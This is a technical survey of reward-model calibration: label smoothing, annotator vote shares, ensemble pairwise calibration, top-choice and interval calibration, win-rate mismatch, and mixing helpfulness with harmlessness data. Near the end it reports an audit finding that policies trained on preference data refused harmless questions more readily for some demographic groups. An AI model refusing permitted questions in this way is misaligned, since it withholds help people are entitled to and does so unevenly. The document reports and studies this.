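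Flipped training labels pulled the UltraFeedback model's predictions towards 50%, which lowered its ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. This helps only if the model was overconfident. For example, if a model predicts 90% but is right on 70% of pairs, and flipped labels lower its prediction to 66% and its accuracy to 68%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. If the model was instead right on 90% of pairs, the same change in prediction opens a gap of about 24 points. Since the error fell, the UltraFeedback model must have been mostly overconfident on RewardBench. Dividing a model's reward margins by 3.3 would also turn a prediction of 90% into 66%, without corrupting any labels.

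### Matching the share of annotators

When several people have labelled a pair, a developer can train on their votes instead of reducing them to one winner. If a share $z$ prefers the first response, the loss becomes

$$-z\log\sigma(m) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the first response's score minus the second's. For $z = 0.75$ the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which predicts 75%. With a hard label it would keep falling as the margin grew.

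Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest getting such shares from a single annotator by defining "slightly better" as "75% of the population would prefer this response". In their experiments, the shares came from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, so the results don't show whether people can estimate what 75% of a population would prefer. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on winners drawn at random from those shares, 81.0% when trained on five grades and 81.9% when trained on the exact shares. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain was only about half a point.

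Halpern and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call pairwise calibration. Ordinary calibration concerns averages over pairs with the same prediction, whereas pairwise calibration compares the prediction with the true share on every pair. It uses an ensemble of $k$ reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, and the error is

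$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big], \qquad \hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big],$$

where $p^*$ is the share of the population that prefers A. Predicting 80% for two pairs whose true shares are 100% and 60% gives an error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, although the average is right.

A small ensemble can get close to the true shares. If we pick $k$ people at random and use a reward function that matches each person's preferences, the variance of the functions' average vote is at most $1/(4k)$, so some ensemble of 25 functions has a squared error of 0.01 or less. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that ensemble, and Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt.

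They therefore fit the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares with a squared-error loss.
2. Subtract the ensemble's prediction from the observed share for each pair.
3. Train the next reward model on these remainders, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Refit all the weights, and repeat until the error on validation data stops falling.

If 70% of annotators prefer A and the first model votes for A, the ensemble predicts 100% and the remainder is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second model towards B. If the second model votes for B, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would reproduce the split exactly, although the same weights must also be used for every other pair.

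Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight 8-billion-parameter models on the four datasets in the table of majority shares. Their baseline was an ideal single reward function that votes for the majority's choice on every pair. For a 70–30 split, it predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Ensembles of two to four models beat this baseline on held-out prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. But the baseline can only vote 0 or 1, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model with a suitable margin can also predict 70%. The result therefore doesn't show that matching vote shares requires an ensemble. Unlike a single model, an ensemble can be used to train a separate policy on each reward function, so that the policies can reflect different views.

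The true share $p^*$ is never known exactly. With $n$ annotators per pair, the observed share varies by chance, and the measured error exceeds the true one by an average of

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}\right].$$

Even a perfect ensemble shows this error. For pairs that split 70 to 30 it has the following size:

| Annotators per pair | Error of a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 |
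| 2 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.021 |

The extra error is the same for every ensemble on a given test set, so it doesn't bias comparisons between ensembles. To estimate the true error, an evaluator can subtract the average of $\hat s(1-\hat s)/(n-1)$, where $\hat s$ is the observed share for a pair. This requires at least two annotators on every pair, and datasets that have them are small. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets with about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each, compared with the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2.

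## Calibration of best-of-several choices, confidence intervals and win rates

A reward model can give correct probabilities for every pair of responses and still misjudge which of several responses people will like best. Reward models have to make this kind of choice in best-of-N sampling and in RewardBench 2, which has four responses per prompt.

### The chance that one of four responses is best

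The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses. If four responses to a prompt have scores $r_1$ to $r_4$, the probability that annotators like response $i$ best is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the four exponentials add up to 31.2:

| Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Chance of being best | Chance after doubling all scores |
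|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 64% | 86% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9% | 2% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3% | 0.2% |

With two responses, the formula gives the Bradley–Terry probability. The probability of a complete ranking is found by applying the formula to the top response, removing it, repeating this for the remaining responses, and multiplying the results. Annotators would rank these four responses in the order of their scores with probability 64% × 67% × 73%, or 31%. Calibration for top choices depends on the scale of the scores, as it does for pairs.

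The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another stay the same whatever other responses are available. Near-copies break this assumption, and a policy can easily produce them when it answers the same prompt several times. Suppose responses A and A′ differ by one comma, and 73% of annotators prefer both to B and choose between A and A′ at random.

| | Annotators | Scores 1, 1, 0 | Scores 0.31, 0.31, 0 |
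|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B in a pair | 73% | 73% | 58% |
| A best of three | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| A′ best of three | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| B best of three | 27% | 16% | 27% |

Scores of 1, 1 and 0 give the right probability for every pair but understate B's chance of being best, because the same answer is counted twice against it. Lowering the scores of the two copies corrects that chance but makes the pairwise probabilities wrong, and no set of scores gets both right.

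### From pairs to full rankings

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for predicted rankings of a fixed set of items, such as political parties. Their strictest notion is full-rank calibration. Take all the cases in which a model gives the same probabilities to all possible rankings; each ranking must then occur as often as predicted. Two other notions concern only part of the ranking:

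- Sub-k calibration is about the order of any k items among themselves. With k = 2 this is pairwise calibration.
- Top-k calibration is about which k items come first, and in what order. With k = 1 it covers only the top choice.

Each notion also has a weaker form, which groups cases by the predicted probability of one outcome instead of by the whole set of probabilities. Thies and colleagues illustrate the difference with two weather forecasts that both give a 30% chance of rain but different chances of sun and snow. If the two forecasts are issued equally often, and it rains on 20% of days with one and 40% of days with the other, the 30% figure is right on average but wrong for each forecast. The two forms are equivalent for a single pair of responses, because one probability determines the other.

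Full-rank calibration implies all the other notions, but in general none of them implies full-rank calibration. Thies and colleagues also prove that neither sub-k nor top-k calibration implies the other in general. The exception is a model calibrated for the ordered top three of four items. The top three determine which item is last, so the model is also calibrated for full rankings and therefore for pairs.

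The gap between pairs and rankings also appears in real data. Thies and colleagues tested several methods on people's rankings of six German parties and of 15 films. A method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but the result was poorly calibrated when they converted its pair probabilities into Plackett–Luce scores.

ECE becomes uninformative for long rankings. Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have 3.6 million, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny, as is its difference from the observed frequency. Thies and colleagues recommend checking ECE on pairs first. If it is high, for example above 0.1, they consider the model miscalibrated for longer rankings too.

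### Top-choice calibration on RewardBench 2

In the same study, Thies and colleagues measured top-choice ECE for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the ties domain, where a prompt has several right answers, and two QRM models, whose training gives scores that don't fit the Plackett–Luce formula. They pooled the four predictions from each remaining prompt, one for each response, and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

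The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, without exponentials. This could give negative probabilities, and adding a constant to every score would change the probabilities. The paper uses exponentials of the scores elsewhere, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The ranking of models by ECE agreed most closely, though not perfectly, with their ranking by overall leaderboard score. Among the individual domains, agreement was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and focus responses can be partly right, whereas a small slip makes a whole maths answer wrong. The instruction-following domain is also small, so noise may contribute.

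Top-choice ECE is not on the same scale as pairwise ECE. Suppose a model gives its favourite response a probability $c$, divides the rest equally among the other three, and is right on a share $a$ of prompts. A quarter of the predictions have a gap of $|c-a|$, and three quarters have a gap of one third of that, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac14|c-a| + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13|c-a| = \tfrac12|c-a|.$$

A model that is 95% confident and right 75% of the time has a top-choice ECE of 0.10. The same confidence and accuracy on pairs would give 0.20.

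Thies and colleagues read the strong but imperfect correlation as a sign that calibration captures an aspect of quality beyond accuracy, but similar confidence across models, with some differences in score scale, could also produce it. If every model on the leaderboard were about 95% confident, ECE would be half the distance from 95% to the accuracy, and the two rankings would be identical. Differences in score scale would then make the rankings diverge, and a single temperature per model could remove those differences. Measuring ECE again after temperature scaling would show how much of the remaining divergence is due to something other than score scale.

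### Reward models that output an interval

Some reward models give each response a range of plausible scores as well as a single score. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing such ranges. One trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and uses the average of their outputs as the score $r$ and the standard deviation as the uncertainty $u$. The range runs from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where the developer chooses $\beta$.

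The range is meant to express a lack of training data, not disagreement among annotators. A prediction of 50% with a narrow range means there is good evidence that people are split, while a wide range means there is too little evidence to tell.

Score ranges for two responses give bounds on the preference probability. If A scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and B scores 0.5 ± 0.4, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 82%. The smallest plausible margin is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, which gives 65%, and the largest is 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4, which gives 92%.

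Adding a constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its preference predictions, but it can make confidence intervals based on an ensemble's standard deviation far too wide. If two networks' scores differ by a constant 100, their predictions agree, but the standard deviation for each response is about 71. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

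### A score for intervals, and its blind spots

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two ranges don't overlap, which means that both probability bounds lie on the same side of 50%. A prediction is true if the chosen response has the higher score, and false otherwise. Every test pair then belongs to one of four groups: confident true (CT), unconfident true (UT), confident false (CF) or unconfident false (UF). The ranking score combines the four counts:

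$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}, \qquad T = CT + UT, \quad F = CF + UF.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the number of confident true predictions minus the number of confident false ones, divided by the total number of pairs, so accuracy matters more. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise.

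The first five rows below use counts from *RewardUQ*'s examples, each with 110 pairs. For model 1, the score at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 40/(100 + 2) − 2/(10 + 20), or 0.33.

| Model | CT | UT | CF | UF | Accuracy | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
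| 4 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 91% | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 6 (model 1 with zero-width ranges) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 91% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

At $\alpha = 0$, models 1, 2 and 3 get the same score, although model 2 is more accurate and model 3 is confidently wrong more often. At $\alpha = 1$, the score does not depend on whether unconfident predictions are correct, so model 4 ties with model 1 despite being right on fewer than half the pairs. Model 5 also ties with them, although it is confident in all of its mistakes.

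The compromise gives each of these models a different score, but it doesn't rank them sensibly. Model 4 scores nearly twice as high as model 1 because it is right so rarely that its 40 confident correct predictions make up most of its correct predictions. Model 6 scores highest, although its ranges carry no information.

The groups also depend on $\beta$, because a larger $\beta$ widens all the ranges and makes more predictions count as unconfident without changing the scores. *RewardUQ* sets $\beta$ to 2 for the ensemble of small networks and to 0.5 for a Bayesian method, so the comparison between them partly reflects those settings. If two responses are equally popular, a model that correctly gives them equal scores counts as unconfident, however certain those scores are, because their ranges always overlap.

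No method had the best ranking score in every setting. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose model.

### Calibration error of the bounds

*RewardUQ* does not rely on the ranking score alone. When tuning each method, it first sets aside configurations whose ECE exceeds 0.05 or whose bounds have a calibration error above 0.01. A lower bound is calibrated if the observed frequency is at least as high as the bound. The expected bound calibration error sorts the lower bounds into bins and averages the violations:

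$$\text{EBCE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\underline{p}_m - \bar y_m,\; 0\big),$$

where $\underline{p}_m$ is the average lower bound in bin $m$. If the lower bound is 65% for a group of pairs and annotators prefer the first response in 60% of them, the error is 5 points. If they prefer it in 80%, the error is zero. Upper bounds need no separate figure on a symmetrised test set, because a lower bound of 65% for A over B is an upper bound of 35% for B over A.

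A model whose bounds are 0% and 100% for every pair has no bound error, so bound error should be reported with the share of confident predictions. If the ranges have zero width, the bound error is half the ECE. Model 6 would therefore pass *RewardUQ*'s threshold only with an ECE below 0.02. This requirement partly protects against the ranking score's bias toward narrow ranges.

EBCE compares bounds with label frequencies in groups of pairs. It can't test coverage, which is how often a range contains the true reward, because nobody observes the true reward.

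### Rank among a policy's own responses

Several papers use "calibration" for other properties of rewards, as Halpern and colleagues do for the votes of an ensemble. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* addresses reward models that favour responses expressing high confidence, regardless of their quality, and calls a method for countering that bias "calibrated reward modeling".

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated reward of a response as the share of a policy's own responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half:

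$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > r(x,z)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) = r(x,z)]\Big].$$

It measures how highly the reward model rates a response compared with what the policy usually writes for that prompt. Balashankar and colleagues estimate it by drawing 100 responses per prompt. With 95% probability, all the estimates for a given prompt are then within 14 percentage points of their true values.

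If ties are negligible, best-of-N sampling multiplies a response's probability by $N \cdot C^{N-1}$, where $C$ is its calibrated reward, the share of other responses it beats. With N = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median response becomes half as likely.

To test whether ordinary reward models are calibrated in this sense, Balashankar and colleagues took 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 responses to each and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied between prompts. The researchers conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

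That test uses no human labels, so its result doesn't show whether preference probabilities are calibrated. A reward model that ranked every response in the opposite order to people's preferences would still lie exactly on the diagonal if its scores were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Doubling all scores doesn't change the calibrated reward, but it can make the preference probabilities badly calibrated.

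Converting scores to ranks also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the responses to one prompt have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and those to another from −3 to 3. The best response gets a calibrated reward close to 1 in both cases, but its predicted chance of beating the median response is 51% for the first prompt and 95% for the second.

### Win rates between policies

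Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, ask whether a reward model favours the responses of particular policies more than people do. They compare it with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. For policies O and R, the ratings imply a win rate, and the reward model's average prediction over $N$ prompts gives another:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^O) - r(x_i, y_i^R)\big).$$

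The "mismatch degree" is $|\hat P - P|$ divided by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$, where $P$ is the win rate implied by Elo ratings and $\hat P$ is the win rate predicted by the reward model. If O trails R by 70 Elo points, it should win 40% of the time. A reward model that predicts 78% has a mismatch degree of 0.38/0.60, or 0.63.

Zhu and colleagues tested five reward models on responses from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences. They chose this pair of policies for its large mismatch. The mismatch degree ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, and a Skywork model had the highest value. When five other policies replaced the Gemma model, the same Skywork model's mismatch degree was between 0.03 and 0.23.

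To correct the bias, they add one constant to all of O's scores, chosen so that the average prediction matches the Elo win rate. If every margin in the example above were the same, the constant would be −1.67. When a reward model is in use, its input doesn't identify the policy that wrote a response, so they relabel the preference pairs with the shifted scores and train the reward model further on the new labels.

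Matching an average is a much weaker requirement than calibration on pairs. Suppose O wins on 40% of prompts, and the reward model gives it a win probability of 1 on a different 40% and 0 on the rest. The mismatch degree is zero, but the reward model is right on only 20% of the prompts. A mismatch can also have causes other than bias towards one policy. If O's responses should win 73% of the time and the reward model's scores are all twice too large, its average prediction could be 88%. The right correction would then be to divide all the scores by a temperature rather than add a constant to one policy's scores.

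The correction can also overshoot. Before it was applied, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.6 times as often, so the new labels were biased against emojis.

Zhu and colleagues recommend using the mismatch degree to diagnose which reward models need correction. Across 11 pairs of policies, it had a correlation of 0.75 with the Skywork model's improvement on RM-Bench after the correction. Most of that correlation arises because the pairs that include Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO have large mismatches and mostly larger gains than the other pairs. Among the six pairs that include that model, the correlation is only 0.09.

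## Mixed preference datasets in testing and training

Many preference datasets combine several smaller ones. Anthropic's dataset has comparisons about helpfulness and others about harm, RewardBench 2 has six domains, and the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2 came from more than 40 public sources. Accuracy and calibration error measured on a whole mixture depend on the proportions of its parts and can hide large differences between them.

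### Pooled accuracy and average accuracy

Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of 9,000 chat pairs and 80% of 1,000 maths pairs. It gets 6,300 + 800 = 7,100 pairs right, so its pooled accuracy is 71%. This is the chance that it is right on a random pair from this test set. The simple average of the two accuracies, which gives chat and maths equal weight, is 75%. A developer who expects 40% of prompts to be about maths and the rest to be chat should weight the accuracies by those proportions, which gives 74%.

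The choice of weights can change which model scores higher. A second model with 71% on chat and 74% on maths has a higher pooled accuracy (71.3%) but a lower equal mean (72.5%).

On RewardBench 2, the weighting of domains can change which model ranks higher. The overall score is an equal mean of domains that contain between 102 and 495 prompts, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt. Malik and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, an overall score of 79.5, against 76.7 for the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts reverses the order, with Gemini at 80.4 and QRM at 83.0. Gemini is far better on the small domains of maths and precise instruction following, and worse on the two large domains of safety and focus.

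Equal weights also make the estimate somewhat less precise. In the example with chat and maths, the standard error is 0.45 points for the pooled accuracy and 0.68 points for the equal mean, because half of the equal mean comes from only 1,000 pairs.

A lower accuracy on one subset doesn't always mean that the model is worse at that kind of task. If annotators disagree so often about chat responses that the best possible accuracy is 73%, then 70% is close to that limit, while 80% on maths pairs with checked answers would leave much more room for improvement. Accuracy also depends on how the responses were generated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the earliest policies, 70% of pairs collected with rejection sampling and 67% of pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning.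 Better responses were harder to tell apart, so adding newer pairs to a test set can lower the pooled accuracy of a reward model that hasn't changed.

### Calibration errors that cancel

Pooling subsets of preference data can hide a reward model's miscalibration. For example, a model might give its favoured response an 80% probability in every pair across two subsets of equal size. If it is right on 90% of the pairs in the first subset and 70% in the second, it is underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second, with an ECE of 0.1 on each. On the pooled data it is right 80% of the time, so the ECE is 0.

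Pooling can hide calibration error in this way, but it can't create any. To see why, let $D_{g,m}$ be the sum of $y_i - \hat p_i$ over the predictions from subset $g$ that fall in bin $m$. With $n_g$ predictions in subset $g$ and $n$ in total,

$$\text{ECE}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_m |D_{g,m}|, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m \Big|\sum_g D_{g,m}\Big|.$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

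$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_m\sum_g |D_{g,m}| \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{ECE}_g.$$

The two sides are equal if no bin contains subsets with errors in opposite directions.

This inequality requires the same bins for every subset. If an evaluator fits equal-size bins to each subset separately, errors can cancel within a subset's wide bin but still appear in the narrower pooled bins. The inequality also requires weighting each subset by its size. A model with an ECE of 0.10 on 9,000 pairs and 0 on another 1,000 has a pooled ECE of 0.09, which is higher than the unweighted mean of 0.05.

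Some of the gap between the pooled ECE and the subset average is noise, since smaller samples give larger ECEs. A calibrated model with predictions near 75% has an average ECE of 0.024 on 2,000 pairs with ten bins. Splitting the pairs into two subsets of 1,000 raises the average to 0.035, even though the model is calibrated on both. Simulating labels from the model's predictions for each subset shows how large a gap to expect from noise alone.

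Calibration errors on different subsets don't cancel in log loss or the Brier score, because the pooled value is the weighted average of the subset values. But the pooled value alone doesn't show whether the model is miscalibrated on the subsets. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, the pooled log loss is 0.50, the same as for a model that predicts 80% and is right 80% of the time on both subsets.

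### A temperature for each dataset

Temperature scaling on the pooled data leaves this model unchanged, because the best single temperature is 1. Any other temperature would also give all the pairs one common confidence $c$. The average error over the two subsets would then be

$$\tfrac12|0.9 - c| + \tfrac12|c - 0.7| \;\ge\; 0.1,$$

so no single temperature improves on the original predictions.

Using a separate temperature for each subset corrects both. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a margin of 1.39. In the underconfident subset, dividing the margins by 0.63 raises them to 2.20, which gives a prediction of 90%. In the overconfident subset, dividing by 1.64 lowers them to 0.85, which gives 70%. The average log loss falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

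A difference this large would be obvious with 100 pairs from each subset, but smaller ones take much more data to detect. If margins are near 1.39 and the log odds that the reward model is right grow 10% more slowly with the margin in one subset than in the other, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 5,000 pairs from each.

During testing, the evaluator knows which dataset each pair came from. A new prompt does not come with that information, so a developer who wants to use separate temperatures needs a rule or a classifier to choose between them. Dividing rewards by a constant that depends only on the prompt never changes which response scores highest, so it does not affect best-of-N sampling, but it does affect policy training. With the two temperatures in the example, the same raw margin becomes 2.6 times as large for one kind of prompt as for the other, and the policy will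 move further from its starting point on the prompts with the larger margins. That seems sensible if people really are more divided about the other prompts. If the preference labels for those prompts merely contain more mistakes, the correction weakens a reward that favored the right responses.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one training set

Anthropic's 2022 experiments are the main early reference for training on mixed preference data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which was then labelled as the rejected one. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so any pooled result mostly reflects helpfulness.

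Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against margin for two reward models. The model trained and tested only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, while the one trained and tested on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. They did not report expected calibration error for either model.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the training data and the test data changed together. Mixing may have shrunk the model's margins on helpfulness pairs, or those margins may have stayed the same while the margins on harmlessness pairs were too small. Wherever the pooled accuracy lies above the logistic curve, the accuracy for at least one kind of pair must too, but the plot doesn't separate the two kinds. Testing the mixed model on helpfulness pairs alone would have shown which explanation was right.

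In another experiment, the team varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the results don't depend on the amount of data. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind, so they often preferred the response that its annotators had rejected. Temperature scaling can't correct this, since dividing a model's scores by a positive number doesn't change which response it prefers. At best, it can divide them by an extremely large number, which moves every prediction close to 50%.

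When the mixture contained both kinds of data, the mean of the two test accuracies depended much more on the proportions for small models than for large ones. For small models, the mean rose gradually to a distinct peak in the middle. For large models, it rose steeply near the two ends and was flat in between, so a modest share of each kind was enough to reach that level. This difference matters when choosing a mixture by testing small models.

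Bai and colleagues also kept all the data and multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a constant:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 10\}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. These must be percentage points, although the paper doesn't say so, because the main text gives the same numbers for the decrease in accuracy. Relative changes in accuracy and error would be different.

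The mean of the two accuracies was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1, as expected if each loss is a sum over its pairs. There are 2.2 times as many helpfulness pairs, so a $\lambda$ of 2.2 gives both kinds of pair the same total weight, as the mean accuracy does.

The experiments on proportions and weights measured accuracy, not calibration. In principle, neither proportions nor weights should affect the probabilities of a sufficiently flexible model. Multiplying the loss on a pair by 10 doesn't change which prediction minimizes it, so the best prediction is still the true frequency. Weights matter when the model can't fit everything, because they determine where it makes its errors.

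Mixing datasets didn't always hurt performance. When the team added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large models did as well on each kind of comparison as models trained on that kind alone. The difficulty of mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data therefore seems to come from the conflict between the two goals.

### Conflicting criteria

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the public version of Anthropic's dataset. They read 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful and sorted them into three groups:

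| Type of chosen response | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Fails to help, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Still harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Useless responses often win harmlessness comparisons but would usually lose helpfulness comparisons. This could explain why a model trained on one kind of data did worse than chance on the other. Crowdworkers could only choose between the two responses they saw, so the harmful responses in the last row are not necessarily labelling errors.

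Suppose that 80% of annotators who judge helpfulness prefer response A, but only 30% of those who judge harmlessness do. If the two kinds of label are equally common in training and the model's input doesn't show which criterion applies, its best prediction is 55%. That prediction is 25 points too low for helpfulness labels and 25 points too high for harmlessness labels, but it is calibrated on an equal mixture. If the test set instead contains nine helpfulness labels for every harmlessness label, 75% of the labels favor A, and the prediction is 20 points too low. A mismatch between the training and test proportions can by itself cause calibration error on the pooled test set.

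The prompt often reveals the criterion. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score it accordingly, and that larger models do this better. Chehbouni and colleagues found very different topics in the two parts of the dataset, such as cooking and history in one and piracy and alcohol in the other. But some supposedly harmful prompts are innocent, including one about whether time only flows forward. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are also more common in the harmlessness data, so a model could learn to treat them as signs of danger. The policies that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the dataset refused harmless questions more readily for some demographic groups than for others.

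A reward model can also receive the criterion as an input. It can then predict 80% for a pair under one criterion and 30% under the other, instead of 55% for both. Without that input, the criterion is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call "hidden context", which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trains reward models with the criterion as an input, using the same three researchers' extended version of Anthropic's data. In the original data, questions from the helpfulness part always have helpfulness labels, so a model can't learn how the same responses compare under the other criterion. The extended version adds the missing labels. The experiment uses six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with different proportions of original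 and added combinations of question and criterion.

### Noise and score scale

Two datasets can produce opposite calibration errors even when they use the same criterion. Suppose their pairs are equally clear, but a quarter of the labels in one dataset are flipped at random. Where 90% of the clean labels favour a response, only 70% of the noisy ones do. A model that can't tell the datasets apart will predict 80% for both, so its errors cancel as in the earlier example.

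Shen and colleagues trained reward models on equal numbers of pairs from different datasets, tested them all on RewardBench, and found that some datasets led to much more confident predictions than others. A model trained on several such datasets has to use a single output layer to produce large margins for some prompts and small ones for others. It can learn to do this if it recognises the kind of prompt, but this takes capacity and data.

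Another option is to have the model predict a variance for each response along with its score. *RewardUQ* describes this approach, in which each score is a draw from a normal distribution and the preference probability is an average over the draws. More variance moves the probability towards 50% without changing the average scores. For example, a score margin of 2.2 normally gives a probability of 90%, but if the margin has a standard deviation of about 4, the probability drops to about 70%. The model could then give the same average scores to clean and noisy data and predict a higher variance for the noisy data.

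None of this fully explains the underconfidence in Anthropic's mixed model. The training and test data came from the same mixture, so errors caused by conflicting criteria or uneven noise should largely cancel in the pooled plot. If a model is underconfident at every margin, multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above 1 would lower the log loss, and further training should move the scores in that direction. More likely, the scores were still growing when training ended, since the models saw the data only once, and a mixture may take longer to learn than helpfulness alone.

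Measuring calibration separately on each kind of pair would help to distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't tell which criterion applies | Predictions near 50% where the criteria conflict | Stating the criterion in the input |
| Some labels are noisier | Underconfident on clean data, overconfident on noisy data | Cleaner labels, or a predicted variance |
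| The model applies one score scale to all data | Errors in opposite directions, even with clean labels | A temperature for each dataset |
| Training ended too early | Underconfident on all data | One shared temperature, or more training |

Separate temperatures only partly correct for randomly flipped labels.

### Composition against dataset size

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily make a better reward model. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large samples from four public datasets and found that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. This comparison is probably from RewardBench's safety category, where SafeRLHF led at every sample size. UltraFeedback led on chat, and Anthropic's dataset led on reasoning. Which training set looks best therefore depends partly on how the test categories are weighted.

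Training on more data from a source helped more on held-out pairs from that source than on RewardBench. Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% each time the training set doubled. Larger models gained less from doubling than smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data made little difference for most combinations of dataset and category, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The datasets also differ in how redundant they are. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of the accuracy they got from all of it, while a tenth to a quarter of Anthropic's dataset was enough. SafeRLHF's much smaller size doesn't fully explain the difference, because LMSYS has about as many pairs as SafeRLHF and was more redundant.

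Shen and colleagues also looked at how similar the two responses in each pair were. Anthropic's dataset has many more near-identical responses than UltraFeedback. Training only on pairs with clearly different responses often helped the model with 350 million parameters, but it made little difference for models with a billion or more parameters when the number of pairs stayed the same.

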